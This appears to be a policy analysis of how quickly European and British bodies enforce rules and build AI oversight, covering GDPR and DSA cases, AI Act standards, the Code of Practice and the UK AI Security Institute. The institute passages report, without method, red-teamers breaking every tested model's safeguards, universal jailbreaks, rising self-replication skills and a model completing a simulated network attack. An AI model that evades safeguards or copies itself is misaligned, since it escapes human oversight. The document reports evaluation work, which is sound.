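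Regulators mostly blame a shortage of people and technical knowledge. Only five told the Board that they had enough staff. Staff numbers rose at all but two authorities between 2020 and 2024, and Ireland's rose by 79 per cent, the most in the EU, but the work grew as well. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) reported 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45 per cent more than the year before, and said that many people had used AI to help write their complaints, which made the paperwork longer. It finished four large inquiries that year.

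The GDPR requires authorities to handle every complaint, including the many they consider trivial, which leaves less time for investigations they would choose themselves. Coordination also takes staff. In 2023 the Board's work alone took the equivalent of 16 full-time employees in Ireland and 12 in France.

Small cases can still move quickly. Ireland's median time for handling a complaint was three months, according to the Commission, so the years of delay occur largely in big cases against companies with good lawyers. Those cases matter most for predicting how the EU will deal with AI developers.

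### Fines under appeal

In Ireland no fine is payable until a court confirms it, and an appeal blocks collection until the case ends. By 20 April 2026 the Data Protection Commission had imposed about €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5 per cent. Eleven fines on technology companies, worth €4.02 billion in total, were under appeal. The regulator had collected only two fines from technology companies, €17 million from Meta and €450,000 from Twitter.

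WhatsApp received a €225 million fine in August 2021. Its appeal was still pending 56 months later and had by then lasted longer than the whole investigation of noyb's complaints.

By the Commission's 2024 count, Ireland accounted for two-thirds of GDPR fines by value, so its courts matter a great deal. But other countries have their own rules on appeals, so the Irish collection rate may not apply to them. An uncollected fine also does not mean that the regulator was wrong. The Commission's report does not include the overall share of decisions that courts have overturned. According to the report, companies challenged all 26 decisions against them in Romania and 23 per cent in the Netherlands, and challengers had the highest success rate in Belgium, at 39 per cent.

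Unpaid fines would matter less if companies had already changed their behaviour. The Commission's report says that large fines have led companies to take data protection seriously, but its evidence comes from interviews with the regulators that impose them. Courts can also delay orders. In April 2025 Ireland's regulator ordered TikTok to suspend transfers of Europeans' data to China. The High Court stayed the order that year and has since asked the regulator to reassess it, according to the law firm Maples Group. For anyone worried about dangerous AI models, this is more discouraging than the unpaid fines, because they would need orders to stop a company's activity.

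### The law to speed up enforcement

The Commission noted the need for faster cross-border cases in June 2020. It proposed a procedural regulation on 4 July 2023, and Parliament and the Council agreed on it on 16 June 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*. Authorities will have to discuss the scope of a case early, before they settle on their positions, and they will share an electronic file. Routine investigations should end within 15 months and simpler procedures within 12, with extensions for complex investigations, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*.

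The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027. According to the Irish law firm Matheson, it covers only cases that begin after that date. Its first 15-month deadline will therefore fall in July 2028, more than ten years after the GDPR began to apply.

The GDPR's procedural rules took 29 months to get from proposal to entry into force, compared with eight for the Digital Omnibus on AI, although both laws adjusted an existing system. Unlike the Omnibus, the procedural rules did not have to be finished by a set date.

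### What the GDPR can predict about the AI Act

The GDPR is a reasonable guide to the parts of the AI Act that national authorities will enforce, such as the rules for hiring software. Those authorities also depend on national budgets. In 2024 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warned that the AI Act would give extra tasks to data protection authorities that already lacked money and staff.

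The comparison with the GDPR is weaker for general-purpose models. Only the Commission enforces the rules for these models, so its draft decisions don't face objections from two dozen other regulators. It also oversees few companies, whereas Europe's data protection authorities receive over 100,000 complaints a year.

Having one regulator removes only one source of delay, however. Companies can still appeal, and the duties are newer and more technical. An official can read a consent screen in an afternoon, but finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes specialists and access to the model, and no earlier decisions establish how much testing is enough. I expect the AI Office to take less than Ireland's 55 months, but it seems unlikely to match France's eight months in a contested case about a model's capabilities.

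### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms to limit illegal content and other harms, is a closer match. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains that the European Commission alone enforces the duties on systemic risk for the largest platforms and search engines, and can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission proposed the law in December 2020 and named the first of these large services in April 2023. By November 2026 three cases had ended in fines. The Commission publishes the date of each step.

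| Company | First request for information | Case opened | Preliminary findings | Fine | Full months from opening to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 October 2023 | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | €120 million, 5 December 2025 | 23 |
| Temu | 28 June 2024 | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | €200 million, 28 May 2026 | 18 |
| AliExpress | 6 November 2023 | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | €550 million, 20 July 2026 | 28 |

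The decision against X was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, that its advertisement archive was not transparent enough and that the company obstructed researchers who wanted data. X then had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to fix the other problems (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission accepted X's action plan in July 2026, almost 31 months after opening the case.

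Ireland's GDPR case against X, then called Twitter, also took 23 months. The single enforcer was no faster in this comparison, though it had to prove three violations, while Ireland had a much narrower question about one data breach.

Nine days before the fine, the DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) discussed why there were still no sanctions. It pointed to the complexity of the law and considered the influence of geopolitics. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the Commission's explanation is that its decisions have to hold up in court and that it wants better services more than fines.

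Some politicians have not accepted this. In September 2026, after Meta reached a settlement with 48 American states over addictive design, 52 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to move faster, Eunews (2026) reported. A Commission spokesman replied that the American case had lasted three years, while the EU had reached the same preliminary conclusions in two. The comparison makes the Commission look better than it should, because its preliminary findings, unlike the settlement, do not bind Meta.

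The Commission has sometimes obtained binding commitments much sooner than fines. On 22 April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days. On 5 August the Commission made the company's commitments legally binding, 15 weeks after opening the case and 16 months before the fine on X. TikTok could meet the demand by switching off one feature in a new app, which probably explains much of the speed. The Commission also opened a case about Meta in April 2024, but Meta's commitments to simplify the reporting of illegal content on Facebook and Instagram became binding only in late 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

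The three fines came between 23 and 32 months after the first request for information. If the AI Office moves at the same pace after its requests of 24 August 2026, its first fine will come between July 2028 and May 2029. It could come later, because this range is based only on cases that have finished. The Commission opened a case against Meta over the protection of children in May 2024 and had not reached a final decision more than 30 months later.

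The AI Office could also move faster than this because it has earlier contact with developers. A developer that can withdraw a model from Europe overnight could settle a case as quickly as TikTok did. Officials also have a second route to one of the largest developers, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026. But the DSA cases so far have mostly concerned things that outsiders can see, such as a checkmark, an advertising archive or a shop selling illegal goods. The AI Office depends on developers for much of the evidence about incidents during their own testing.

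## European technical standards for AI

The EU's AI Act will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU to manage the systems' risks, keep logs, use suitable data and run a quality management system. The Act sets out these duties in fairly general terms. It does not specify, for example, how often a firm selling hiring software should retest its product or how much bias is too much. Legislators left such details to technical standards, in which experts describe methods that companies can follow and auditors can check.

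EU product law has worked this way since 1985, according to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman. Companies don't have to follow the standards. But once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Under this "presumption of conformity", the authorities have to prove a breach.

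### How Europe makes a standard

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of Europe's three recognised standards bodies. For AI it chose two of them, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies.
2. Experts write a draft in a committee. They choose verbs carefully, because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. An annex matches the clauses to articles of the law.
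3. The national bodies open the draft to public comment, a stage called the enquiry.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission assesses the result. Its checklist includes whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. Governments and the European Parliament can still object afterwards.

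CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. Experts join through their national bodies, and more than 20 countries take part. Seven Commission officials attend as observers, most of them from the AI Office. They explain the law and point out problems, but they do not write the standards or vote on them.

### From the request to the first standard

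The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025) gives the original deadline as 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, more than 14 months after that deadline.

| Date | Event | Calendar months since the request |
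|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards | 0 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | 15 |
| February 2025 | Commission officials review all the drafts | 21 |
| 30 April 2025 | The original deadline passes | 23 |
| June 2025 | The Commission revises its request | 25 |
| October 2025 | The quality management draft is ready for public enquiry | 29 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 | 38 |
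| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal | 41 |

The last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert, which identifies the citation as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

The planned 23 months ran only to adoption by CEN and CENELEC, so they should be compared with 38 months, not 41. But the plan covered the whole set of standards, and only one was adopted in those 38 months. Counted from the creation of JTC 21, the total is more than five years.

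The committee took 29 months to draft a text for public enquiry. The enquiry, approval, assessment and citation together took 12 months.

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The enquiry draft, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, is more than 50 pages long. It has clauses on staff competence, suppliers, changes to a system after its release, and reporting serious incidents. A company could turn most of these into procedures and show the paperwork to an inspector.

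EN 18286 is a quality management standard, so it covers how a company organises its work. Other standards will have to settle how to test an AI system for bias or protect it from hackers, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates a little when it says, "This standard changes everything". The enquiry draft of EN 18286 already relied on one of these other standards. For more on fundamental rights, it referred readers to an annex of the risk management standard, which was then still a working draft.

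Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the standards still in development in July 2026, which covered risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, computer vision, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October, reports that none of these had appeared by that date.

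The remaining standards now have to be ready by 2 December 2027, when most of the high-risk duties begin to apply. If they take the same 12 months as EN 18286 to get from enquiry to citation, drafts that reach enquiry after December 2026 will be too late. Even a draft that reaches enquiry that month would leave companies no time to use the standard before the duties begin.

The Act did not legally depend on the standards, since companies can comply by working out their own methods and defending them to the authorities. But the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

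### Why the drafting was slow

The JTC 21 secretariat explained the delay in a presentation to national governments, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It said that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. It gave August 2026 as the revised deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives August 2025, probably by mistake, since the Commission revised its request only in June 2025.

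The law was also changing while the committee worked. The Commission sent its request a month before Parliament adopted its position on the Act and 15 months before the Act entered into force. It presumably started early to save time, as Ofcom did with online safety in Britain. But the committee had to start from a draft of the law, and the Commission did not adopt a request matching the final version until after the original deadline had passed.

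This probably explains only part of the delay. In 2024 the Commission asked for standards on digital product passports, which are electronic records about a product, and it amended that request in 2025 too. CEN, CENELEC and the third standards body, ETSI, had several of them ready in 2026, according to a decision in the Official Journal of the European Union. The work took less than three years, on a subject with fewer arguments about people's rights.

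JTC 21 could have borrowed more from global AI standards than it did. The global standards bodies ISO and IEC had published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. The Commission ruled that this standard could not support Article 17 of the Act, partly because ISO defines risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to a newsletter from the ETUC (2024), Europe's trade union confederation. The ISO/IEC AI committee had published 44 standards by July 2026, but they saved JTC 21 less work than one would expect from so many.

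In February 2025, two months before the deadline, Commission officials reviewed the drafts and found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. These basic faults were found late even though Commission observers had been attending the meetings.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors business lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients. EU judges had ruled in 2024 that the public should have access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. That makes it more important to know who writes them.

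The Commission replied that industry would inevitably have a central role, since companies have much of the expertise and are the main users of standards. It also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But it holds no official statistics, and "independents" may include the consultants whose clients the campaigners wanted to know about. The number of experts from each group is also weak evidence of who does most of the drafting.

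There is some evidence against the charge of domination. A small-business association, Small Business Standards, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC says its experts contributed to that standard from the beginning (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

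Nobody has shown whether these disputes delayed the standards, or by how much. They are better evidence of why people distrust the standards than of why the standards are late.

### The fast track

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional package of measures to speed up the development of standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments before the usual public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the end of 2026.

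The objection is that this weakens the consensus that gives a standard its authority. A working group that receives a nearly finished text can correct it but has less chance to change the text's approach. Without a formal vote, the committee would also leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. For example, the Commission could give legal effect to a clause on monitoring workers before anyone had dealt with a trade union's objection to it.

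CEN and CENELEC answered that the enquiry stayed open to everyone and that the measures were temporary. The Commission can also still refuse to cite a bad standard. A stronger reply is that slow procedures are not especially inclusive either, since a large company can more easily afford to send someone to meetings for five years. The Commission's evaluation found that long procedures and the cost of taking part made it harder for consumer, environmental, union and small-business groups to contribute.

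The fast track weakens consensus, and whether that was worth it depends on how much time it saves. The results so far are poor, since none of the six drafts seems to have become a published standard a year after the decision.

If standards are late or inadequate, the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which also give companies a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. A sceptic of the lead-time argument could therefore say that the EU never used its quickest legal route, so the 41 months show how long standards take when a government prefers to wait for consensus.

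### The Code of Practice

The EU took a quicker route for general-purpose models. The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, to write the Code of Practice. Work began with a meeting of almost 1,000 participants on 30 September 2024. The chairs published three drafts and took comments on each. They released the final text on 10 July 2025, just over nine months after that meeting and about two months late.

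The main difference was that the chairs decided what went into the Code. Companies, academics and campaigners could all comment, but the chairs didn't need their agreement. The chairs also had a final law to work from and a much smaller group of companies to write for.

The Code's lack of detail became apparent later. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers only one of the ten commitments in the Code's safety chapter, which requires developers to decide who in the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. The report uses standard methods of legal interpretation to work out what this commitment means in practice, and ends with a detailed checklist. It appeared in October 2026, 15 months after the Code. Standards need interpretation too, but the checklist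 would have been useful to a company organising its safety staff in 2025.

The Code also has less legal weight than harmonised standards. Companies can refuse to sign it, as Meta did in July 2025, and only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, according to the European Commission. The practical difference may be small, because the Commission approved the Code, enforces the rules it covers, and is unlikely to fine a company for following it. The courts, however, could disagree with the Commission.

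### The American framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency with its own technical staff. A law that took effect on 1 January 2021 gave it two years to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST asked for public comments in July 2021, published two full drafts in 2022 and released the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, less than a month late.

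NIST had relevant experience, having produced a similar framework for cybersecurity in a year, between 2013 and 2014. It also had an easier job than JTC 21. Its AI framework groups advice under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept. A company cannot pass or fail it, which makes it useful to almost any organisation but hard for an inspector to enforce.

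| | EN 18286 | Code of Practice | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided the text | National standards bodies, by consensus | Chairs appointed by the AI Office | NIST staff |
| Start | Request, May 2023 | First meeting, September 2024 | Law takes effect, January 2021 |
| Finish | Citation, October 2026 | Publication, July 2025 | Publication, January 2023 |
| Approximate months | 41 | 9 | 25 |
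| Legal benefit of following it | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 | A way to show compliance, without the presumption | None under the law that created it |

The NIST framework took more than twice as long as the Code and has less legal weight, so a document with more legal weight does not always take longer to write. Even counted from July 2021, when NIST first asked for comments, the framework took about 18 months, twice as long as the Code. The Code had an approaching date on which duties would apply to a few well-known companies, and its chairs could settle arguments.

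The Code is the most encouraging of the three cases for someone worried about dangerous capabilities, because it covers the most advanced models. Turning it into a harmonised standard would take much longer. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. If it requested them that December and the work again took 41 months, the first standard would be cited in May 2030.

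## The UK AI Security Institute and the national institutes that followed it

The EU's Code of Practice expects developers to test their most advanced models, but a government that wants to check the results needs its own testers. Britain began recruiting them in 2023. The body now called the AI Security Institute was testing models eight months after ministers announced it, and it needed no new law to do so. It still has no legal power over any company. It has reached three of the five milestones, "proposed", "created" and "first act", but cannot reach "empowered" or "first binding result" unless Parliament changes the law.

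### A taskforce with another purpose

In March 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce ("foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose model), and on 24 April it gave the taskforce an initial £100 million. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would be spent on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted Britain to have its own "sovereign" capabilities, adopt AI widely and set an example on safety, but testing dangerous models was at most a small part of the plan.

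By 18 June, when the government named the technology investor Ian Hogarth chair, the taskforce's priority for the coming months was safety research ahead of a global AI safety summit that Britain would host in November. By September the taskforce described its mission as building a research team to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI. Ministers had given a new purpose to a body that already had an approved budget. The decision to build a government testing team probably came between April and June, which would make the lead time to the first tests five to seven months. A government that first had to secure funding for testing would need longer.

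When Hogarth arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years of such experience and had paused his doctorate to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the newly renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience. On 30 October, Hogarth (2023) reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that the research team had tripled in capacity and had 150 years of combined experience.

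The 150 figure is the team's combined years of experience, which is an odd way to measure a team. One senior professor can add more years than several recent graduates who will do most of the programming. The total also doesn't show how much time each person gave. The research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post at Oxford, and two experts on the social effects of AI came on secondment from a non-profit. The September report also repeatedly invited readers to apply for jobs, so its author had good reason to make the team sound impressive. Even so, going from one researcher to a working team in a few months was fast for a government department.

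At the November summit the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, had already included both safety and security in the institute's scope.

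The institute's funding has grown since. It received £240 million in 2025, has an annual budget of about £66 million and employs more than 100 technical staff, according to *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column in Mint. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, almost two years' spending at that rate. The original £100 million was more than the institute now spends in a year, so a lack of money is unlikely to have limited the team in 2023.

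### Why it was quick

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, took a personal interest in the taskforce. Its chair reported jointly to him and to the technology secretary, and according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, it would have the same delegated authority as the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The AI taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from Sunak's private office, and Downing Street's data science team helped provide computing power. The summit also set a deadline that the government could not move without embarrassment.

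The taskforce was part of the department, whose most senior official answered for the taskforce's spending. It had to follow the Treasury's controls and the normal policy on conflicts of interest. Being part of a department saved time, because ministers did not need a new law or a separate public body with its own board. Ofcom, by contrast, had to wait years for its online safety law.

In its second report, the taskforce wrote about recruiting researchers, "We can’t compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*). Many of the technical staff took a pay cut to join, according to Mint. They came from companies such as DeepMind and Microsoft and from research groups that already worked on AI safety. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that it employs experts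 from around the world.

The department had almost no expertise of its own, so the taskforce drew on organisations outside government. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources, and it agreed to work closely with the taskforce before the summit. The research organisation RAND, the security firm Trail of Bits and others also joined, bringing the number of partners to 11 by the end of October. By June, the leading AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models, though the taskforce did not yet have a team to use it.

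The UK institute is the best case so far for sceptics of the lead-time argument. A government with one suitable researcher set up a testing body within months once the prime minister wanted one. But this is a single case, and the conditions were unusually good. The outside researchers had built up their skills over several years, and Britain was the first G7 government to recruit them for this kind of team. Several governments trying to do the same during a crisis would be competing for the same few hundred people.

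### How the testing improved

The team grew quickly, but its ability to test models took longer to develop.

| Date | What happened | Calendar months since March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The institute starts testing advanced models | 8 |
| May 2024 | It publishes its first results, on five unnamed models | 14 |
| June 2024 | Anthropic says the institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release | 15 |
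| November 2024 | The institute and its American counterpart publish a pre-release test of a newer version | 20 |
| December 2025 | The institute publishes its first report on trends, after testing over 30 systems | 33 |
| April 2026 | It reports that a model completed a whole simulated attack on a company network | 37 |

The May 2024 results covered five models that the public could already use. The testers found that simple tricks could get all five to answer harmful requests, and that several could solve secondary-school-level cyber-security puzzles but struggled with university-level ones. By then the institute could ask a model difficult questions, attack its safeguards and give it simple tasks, but it had not yet shown that it could find a problem before a model's release. It published its first findings from a pre-release test in November 2024, a year after testing began.

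The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes much more ambitious testing. To compare models with experts, the institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry and gave them to people with doctorates, who scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. It also measured how much models help people. Non-experts who used advanced models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible one than those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute then tested some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to see whether they would work.

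Some of these results depended on repeating the same tests over time. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, models succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, the success rate rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, needed 40 times as much effort to break the safeguards of one model as they had needed for another released six months earlier. They still broke the safeguards of every system they tested.

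A new institute might not need two years to reproduce this work. The report covers models released since 2022. The institute did not exist then, so its testers must have gone back to older models, and others could do the same. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which governments, companies and academics now use. The laboratory work and expert comparisons would be harder to copy quickly, because they need specialists, volunteers and secure facilities.

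Outsiders cannot easily judge how good the tests are. The institute keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret, and its trends report does not compare named models. According to Mint, its staff are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements. Beaumont says developers keep working with the institute because its evaluations are rigorous and reproducible. But developers also get expert testing and a government's goodwill, so their cooperation is only modest evidence of quality.

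The testing has led to changes at companies. Beaumont reports that joint work on biological risks with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The institute works with developers to fix such problems. This is the closest it has come to a binding result, but a company could ignore the findings without breaking any law.

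In 2026 the institute tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where testers can safely watch an attack. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from finding a way in to taking control. In April the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. This shows that the institute could build a long, realistic test and run an unusually dangerous model through it at about the time the developer announced the model. The result does not prove that the model could take over a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

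### Access by permission

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised pre-release access around the time of the 2023 summit, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. Six months later, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing. They wanted the next government to identify any developers that had refused, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

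The arrangement worked better after that, until September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's current director, told MPs that no organisation outside the US had access to the model.

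The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But de Zoete pointed out in a letter, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Both accounts can be true only if American officials had finished reviewing Astra before the institute tested it.

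The interruption was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government said the institute was evaluating the latest models, after work with the developers and the US government (Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026)).

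Even a few weeks matter for this kind of testing, because a test that comes after a model's launch can no longer affect the decision to release it. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models on 22 September. The episode also shows that Britain's access depends on a foreign government as well as on companies, which more hiring in London would not have changed.

### The argument over its purpose

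A law giving the institute a right to test models would help against a developer that sells in Britain and refuses to cooperate, but it would not have solved all of September's problems. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a British rule about products on the British market would probably not have covered it. When Washington asked companies to withhold their models, a British duty to share them would have subjected the companies to conflicting demands. They might have obeyed Britain or delayed their British launches.

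British politicians have mostly wanted more than access. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator, noting that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor prevent their release (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants a new law, and recommends a regulator that could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend services (summarised in the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*).

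The committee wants to keep this regulator separate from the institute. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks were acceptable. A good reason to separate them is that a developer may show its problems more willingly to a body that cannot punish it, and de Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for the institute's ability to test important models. But a regulator needs technical staff too. It would either compete with the institute for the same people or rely on the institute's judgement, and relying on it might make companies as wary of the institute as of the regulator.

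The government has been slow to commit to legislation. Asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for the institute, the minister Feryal Clark said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A planned AI bill, which has yet to appear, would have made AI companies' promises binding and turned the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

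By August 2026, according to ITPro's *Reports*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was willing to consider compulsory testing if it became necessary. In October he urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who pointed out that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

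Parliament has also found the institute hard to reach. Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons business committee, complained in a letter to de Zoete that a meeting request had gone almost two months without confirmation. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away. Because the institute relies on companies' trust, it has to keep many secrets, which makes it more important that MPs can question it.

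In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose. It looks fit for the purpose ministers gave it in 2023, which was to help governments understand advanced AI before it surprises them, at least while it can still test models that few other public bodies can examine. In November 2026 it warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. But the institute was never meant to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and nobody else in Britain has that job.

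### The institutes that followed

Other governments set up similar bodies within a few years, usually also without powers over companies. The dates below show when each institute formally opened. Most institutes probably hired their researchers later.

| Country | Announced | Opened | First published model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | December 2023 | February 2024 | 2025, with other countries |
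| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | 2025, with other countries |
| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024, in an existing university centre | November 2024, with Britain and the US |
| South Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | 2025, with other countries |
| India | January 2025 | No single date, as a network of universities | None known |
| France | January 2025 | January 2025, as a network of existing bodies | 2025, with other countries |
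| Australia | November 2025 | Early 2026 | 2025, with other countries, before the institute existed |

Governments took no more than seven months to open the institutes that have clear opening dates. Singapore was the fastest because it gave a new title to a research centre it had founded in 2022, and France grouped public bodies that already worked on computer security and AI. An institute can open by renaming or regrouping existing bodies, so its opening date is weak evidence of its testing capacity.

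Six of the seven countries have contributed to published tests, but the first tests in the table were all joint exercises. In the main joint exercise of 2025, national teams ran shared tests on the same models in different languages to see whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages. This work is useful, and a small team can contribute to it without building a testing programme like Britain's. Judged by their main activities, the institutes in Singapore and South Korea look most like testing bodies. Those in Japan, Canada, France and India mainly coordinate ministries, universities or research funding, and Australia's is too new to classify.

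The institutes cooperate through an international network that Britain helped to start. According to Beaumont, it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name without the word "safety". Its members can share methods, but the most advanced models mostly come from American companies, which decide who may test them before release.

In late November 2026, Burnham offered other countries the institute's expertise and asked the institute to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A government that accepts the offer could have models tested on its behalf much sooner than it could hire its own testers. It would also depend, as Britain does, on American companies and the White House.

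## The United States: a federal institute and state laws

Most of the companies whose consent Britain's institute needs are in the United States. The US government announced its own testing body in 2023, also without legal power over developers. Three years later, the body had been renamed twice, had no permanent director and had about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Meanwhile, several states have passed laws that bind developers, and the federal government has repeatedly tried to override those laws.

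### An institute without an act of Congress

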